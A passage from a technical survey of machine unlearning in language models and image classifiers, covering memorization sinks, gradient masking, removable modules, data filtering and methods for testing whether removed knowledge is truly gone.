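Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and new stories can leave a lot of memorization in the shared units. If the loss per token is 1.5 on new stories and close to zero on memorized ones, closing half the gap raises the loss on memorized stories to 0.75. The model then typically gives the correct next token in a memorized story a probability of 47%, compared with 22% in a new story.

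Developers can use the method without knowing which texts are sensitive, but they have to identify copies of the same text. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. The researchers did not test whether carefully chosen prompts could extract the remaining memorized text.

### Removing one source among millions

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), makes the sinks removable one source at a time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks were used for it. To forget an article, the model switches from that article's combination of sinks to that of the most similar other article.

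The researchers scored each fact by dividing the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. Switching off an article's sinks sharply lowered the score for most facts that appeared only in that article, but hardly changed it for facts that also appeared elsewhere. Some facts that appeared only in that article survived, but a model retrained without the article also got these right, presumably by inferring them from other knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged facts unique to the article and facts that also appeared elsewhere at about the same rate.

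However, switching off a combination leaves the information in the weights, and anyone who has them can switch it back on. The developer could instead set the sinks to zero permanently, but each sink is among the 100 chosen for about 75,000 articles, or 1 in 80. Deleting the sinks of ten articles would remove about 12% of the pool, and doing so for 100 articles would remove about 72%. The method can therefore handle many removal requests if the developer keeps control of the model, but far fewer if the weights are public.

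### Selective gradient masking and removable modules

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows program, returned to removing whole subjects. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every block of a transformer, and treats three kinds of training text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that the text updates |
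|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as something else | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | On | All weights |

The second rule counters co-adaptation because the rest of the model regularly has to work without the reserved weights. The method also blocks weight updates directly, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations. Blocking at the activations changes the gradients of earlier layers and still lets some weights outside the reserved part learn from the target subject.

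In a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units per block for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabeled to measure how much of it the rest of the model learned. After the model had trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens and the researchers had deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second token count to the first, called leakage, was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every Spanish text that the filter misses trains the whole model. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

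In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They again reserved one head and 64 units per block. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which misses biology in articles about other subjects. They compared their model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out only biology articles, and the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, and was better at the neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered one. Restoring its knowledge of biology took about seven times as much further training as it did after RMU.

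The method needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general text. The models were too small to answer WMDP questions meaningfully, so the experiment measured how well they predicted biology articles, not whether they could help with a dangerous task.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to 5 billion parameters and several subjects at once. They give every layer a small feed-forward module for each subject, alongside a large one that is always active. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but, in the main experiment, updates the rest of the model only half the time. In a fifth of the batches of general text, they switch on a random subject's module so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting a module then removes the model's knowledge of that subject.

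Their main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how far a standard model has to train to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 0.6 means the standard model needs 60% of its training to match it. Even a model that never trained on a subject scores well above zero, because general language skills help it predict any text.

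With complete labels, deleting modules gave results close to training without the subjects. When half of the data had no labels, the average score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, so the module method removed much more. Unlabeled text updated the whole model, including every module, but absorption apparently drew much of the text's information about a subject into that subject's module. The modules added at most 10% to the active feed-forward weights. A single training run replaced five filtered ones and gives 16 versions of the model, because the modules can be used in any combination.

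The results do not yet cover models as people use them. Roland and colleagues did not test how training the model afterwards to follow instructions affects the modules. They measured only the loss, and they trained the 5-billion-parameter model only once.

### Leaving the material out

Data filtering is the natural benchmark for all these methods, since a model that never trains on a text has nothing from it to remove. Filtering also seems to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues found that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those trained on filtered data fell further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subjects but stayed close on the rest. This is probably because small models mostly learn general language patterns, which they can get from any text, while larger ones also learn details found only in texts on the subject.

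The difficulty is deciding what to exclude. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data. If that 44% held across the whole dataset, at least 4.5% of the training data was harmless text that the filter removed. Restoring the knowledge by further training was harder in the filtered models than in models that had it removed after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with their own method.

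Filtering has worked less well for a skill that depends on harmless data. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed this ability growing with further training and traced it to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

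Moonshot then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a hint. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). So the remaining training still raised the score by 48 percentage points, and removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the total increase. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the released model matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated hacking exercises.

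K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already finished training, so this is not a clean test of filtering from the start. But it is good evidence that removing explicit security material late in training does not remove a skill the model can assemble from general programming. Reserved weights would face the same problem. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate a skill from one the developer wants to keep when the two overlap heavily.

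### Choosing the target in advance

Gradient routing, selective gradient masking and removable modules all require the developer to name the subject and label some texts about it before training. So does filtering, but it forces a final choice between having the knowledge and not having it. A model with a removable part can come in two versions, one with the knowledge for trusted users such as vaccine researchers and one without it for everyone else. If a danger becomes apparent only after training, no weights are reserved for it. Moonshot's experience suggests this will happen, because the hacking ability came as a side effect of training on code.

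Memorization sinks and the Wikipedia model need only a division of the training data into texts or sources, so developers don't have to choose in advance what to remove. This suits an author who withdraws an article, but not the removal of a dangerous subject, because the Wikipedia model is designed to keep any fact that several articles contain. To remove virology, a developer would have to find every article that teaches it, which is the same labeling problem.

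The reserved part also has to be large enough. *LACUNA* (2026) confined invented personal details to a chosen share of a language model's weights. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did not memorize the details reliably with 1% or 2% of their weights, but did with 5%. If a developer reserves too little for a subject, the model may learn it poorly or store some of it elsewhere.

A developer can wait until after pretraining to choose what to remove by freezing the pretrained model and setting aside separate weights for later training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) does this by routing gradients into small added modules, in models of up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning on examples. However, deleting these modules removes only what the model learned in the later training.

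## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A developer who deletes reserved weights or adjusts trained ones still has to check whether the knowledge is gone. The usual tests, roughly from least to most strict, are output accuracy, membership inference (guessing whether an example was in the training set), probes of hidden layers, and relearning tests.

### Output accuracy

A model passes the simplest test if it does no better on the forget set than a retrained reference model. Passing shows that the model no longer gives the forgotten answers to the test questions. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods which change a language model's weights usually assume such questions can reveal any remaining knowledge.

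Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from outputs can show this. Take any model g, such as a retrained one, that multiplies its last hidden features h_g by weights W. Now add the features h_f of the original model to the same layer, with zero weights to the output:

$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{bmatrix}W & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix}=W\,h_g(x)=g(x)$$

The new model gives the same output as g for every input, so it gets the same score on any test of its outputs. But a probe can still read everything from the new model that it could read from the original. This construction is artificial, so the proof shows only that knowledge can stay hidden, not that real methods hide it.

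### Membership inference

A typical membership attack compares the model's confidence in the right label with that of models trained with and without the example. If the example has a memorization score near zero, the two groups of models behave alike on it and the attack does no better than chance. Passing this test on an easy forget set is therefore little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The attack can also be wrong about retrained models. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) applied such an attack to classifiers retrained without the forget set from ten random starts. It flagged 10% of the forgotten images as forget-set members in all ten classifiers, compared with 0.1% for independent coin flips. The attack evidently flags some images whether or not the network trained on them, so a score is meaningful only when compared with a retrained model's.

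Exact removal can still reveal whose data was removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed examples exactly from small linear classifiers and then tried to identify them. The attack did no better than chance when it used only the new model. When it used both the old and new models, its AUC was 0.95 for a batch of 250 removals and almost 1 for a single removal, because the difference between their weights depends on the removed examples.

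*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) says that membership inference on language models estimates whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a fact.

### Probes of hidden layers

A probe can often recognize the forgotten class even in a model retrained without it, because the class resembles others that the model was trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several retrained models and compare the unlearned model's probe score at each layer with the range of scores from the retrained models. A score above the range suggests that the unlearned model still contains hidden knowledge of the class, and a score below it suggests that the unlearning method removed more than retraining would.

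Researchers used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods stayed within the range of networks retrained without the digit on every probe. Deleting the digit's output unit left all probe scores unchanged. A projection that removed the digit's directions at one layer worked at that layer, but a probe at the next layer could recover part of the information.

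Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned networks with ten retrained ones after removing a class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

Each row of X holds one network's activations for an image, with the average subtracted, and Y holds the other network's. XX^⊤ measures how similar the first network's activations are for each pair of images, so CKA is high if the same pairs have similar activations in both networks. The table shows four of the seven methods tested, including Amnesiac, from 2021, and POUR-D, which works on activations.

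| Network | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | Flagged by membership attack | CKA with retrained networks, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 81.1% | 0.58 |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 26.3% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 96.9% | 11.0% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 4.2% | 0.09 |

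All four methods passed the accuracy test, but SSD barely moved the activations toward those of a retrained network, and SCRUB moved them slightly further away. CKA between retrained networks was mostly 0.78 to 0.84, and none of the seven methods reached that range. The gap also appeared with larger datasets, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, though those tests used only one retrained network each.

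A low CKA with a retrained network does not prove that the network kept its knowledge of the class, since damaged activations also differ from retrained ones. A probe can also miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on language models unlearned with RMU, although certain prompts can still bring out the knowledge.

### Relearning in image classifiers

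Because a relearning test changes the weights, it can reveal knowledge that probes miss. Yong and colleagues trained their networks further on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Networks treated with SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and those treated with POUR-D took 15 or 16 in two of three runs. When they reached 90%, the SSD and POUR-D networks were also more accurate on the other classes than the retrained networks, so they had probably kept useful information about the forgotten class.

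SCRUB relearned the forgotten class in only 4 or 5 epochs, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. A network that assigns every image to the forgotten class would get the same result, so the fast relearning is weak evidence that any knowledge remained. Amnesiac never relearned the class, although its activations were the least like those of a retrained network.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the removal of a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small patch that makes a classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. Projecting the last layer cut the patch's success rate from 95% to 1.5%. After one training step on a batch that included eight images with the patch, the rate rose to 97%. In a network that had never had the backdoor, the rate was only 1% to 2% after the same step, so the step had not taught the trigger from scratch.

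### Training on some facts and testing others

In a language model, training on the forgotten facts can simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this with facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Their standard for complete removal is

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Here Y is the correct answer to a question, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero if the weights contain no information about the answer. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should differ only by chance.

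To estimate how much information remains, they unlearn all the facts, train the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. The recovery rate is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts after this training}}{\text{original model's accuracy on them after the same training}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three removal methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These results cover settings that lowered accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. The rate counts lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If accuracy was 70% before removal and 61.6% after recovery, the rate would be 88%, but only 81% of the original advantage over guessing among four answers would have returned.

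The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing, while RMU's was still high. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training, which confirms that the facts were nearly independent. Benchmarks such as TOFU also use fine-tuned facts, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretrained knowledge.

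Passing this test does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some facts would not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because learning some parts of a skill helps with the rest.

### Methods from 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on newer methods. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the years of 20th-century events.

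| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

MLP Breaking changes the feed-forward outputs for the forget set so they no longer point in their original direction. CIR, from 2025, removes the directions common to many texts from each weight update. MCU, the new method, removes such directions from the activations before computing the loss. With all three, the model lost little general ability, and its accuracy after the relearning test was close to guessing. On filtered WMDP questions, that accuracy was 31.6% for computer security and 26.4% for biology.

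Xiao and colleagues explain the improvement with an approximate formula for the share of a change that further training reverses:

$$\text{share reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Training reverses a change faster in directions along which the activations vary more. In the number of steps it takes to reverse 95% of the change in one direction, training reverses only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Most removal methods mainly change the high-variance directions. In a comparison that removed the same number of directions, removing the highest-variance ones worked better than removing random ones.

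But this explanation also suggests how facts might stay hidden, which is the weakness Deeb and Roger describe. Xiao and colleagues describe the low-variance directions as specific to individual examples, so training on other facts may fail to reverse the changes there even if the model still contains the removed facts. The gain also depends on how the method is implemented. In one variant that treated the average activation differently, accuracy on biology after relearning was 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU.

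The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study that found unlearning about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. As judged by another language model, *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leaks of forgotten answers on TOFU, but it performed worse after the model was trained on the forget set. Such training can reteach the facts, so this result is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's.

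### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Fast relearning can also reflect general ability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it had never seen them. The questions probably contain patterns that reveal some answers, so a model can improve on this test without having kept any of the forgotten facts.

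The measured recovery also depends on the answer format. After further training, unlearned models regained most of their accuracy on biology questions when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO.

Feng and colleagues also question tests that search for a prompt to make a model give forgotten answers. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to encode the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions, which take about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore have contained the answers, but this calculation doesn't show that it did. The researchers in the study that Feng and colleagues criticize had fitted the prompt to fewer than ten questions.

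The best control is therefore a model that never saw the forget set and goes through the same further training. *UNO* (2025) used this control with image generators. Every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the model retrained without the forget set on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity portraits. Large language models are usually too expensive to retrain, so Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, suggest using the best available substitute, such as a version saved before the forget set entered training, and stating how it differs from a retrained model.

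### Why some methods cannot match retraining

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that a method that uses only gradients on the forget set cannot match retraining for every model. They assume linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the forget set, which ignores the order of training. The argument has four steps:

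1. The two orders lead to different weights. Call the difference Δ₀.
2. After t steps of gradient ascent with step size η on k forgotten examples, whose inputs are the rows of X, the difference is

$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\Delta_0$$

3. The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forgotten examples grows at every step, and the rest stays the same. The models' predictions on new data therefore move apart exponentially.
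4. Once they are far enough apart, at most one of the models can be close to a given retrained reference.

A developer could instead retrain each model in its original order, giving two references. The conclusion would still hold for long runs, because the two references differ by a fixed amount while the difference between the unlearned models keeps growing. The proof does not rule out a good match after a few steps.

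To see whether order matters that early, Yu and colleagues trained five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages. They placed a set of refusals to unsafe questions at a different position in each of four runs, then unlearned the refusals. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on school math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. The experiments included no retrained models, so they don't measure how close the unlearned models came to retrained ones.

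The proof covers gradient ascent, and the experiments also cover NPO without a retain term. Neither rules out methods that use retained data, methods such as SISA that prepare for removal during training, or methods that rely on more access to the data or model to provide a certified guarantee.

### Distillation after unlearning

Matching a retrained model's outputs would still not show that the knowledge is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to the reference model's. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model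 did.

A possible remedy is to suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the result, which means training a fresh network to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The new network mostly does not pick up knowledge that no longer affects those outputs. In experiments on unlearning Korean and on unlearning multiplication and division, distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods tested.

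Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly, in a method they call UNDO:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α slowed relearning but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

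That is still a lot of compute for a big model, though developers who already distill their models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step with little extra compute. The gain was also less clear in a more realistic test, using Gemma-2-2B on WMDP. UNDO made relearning slower but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

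### When suppressed outputs are enough

Yoon and colleagues agree that some uses require only that a model stop giving certain answers. A company that runs a model on its own servers may only need to keep it from reciting a novel. But they object to calling this unlearning, a term they would reserve for removing the influence of a specified dataset. Deeb and Roger likewise say that safety may not require removing information if it is hard enough to access, but they warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to access.

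Suppressing a model's outputs and removing what it learned from particular data can require opposite results. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission. If the model now refuses those exact problems, the outputs are suppressed, but it may have kept the general skill it gained from the solutions. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, removal has failed. But if the answer to one of the problems also appears in permitted data, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. Suppression is least adequate for open-weight models because anyone can train them further.
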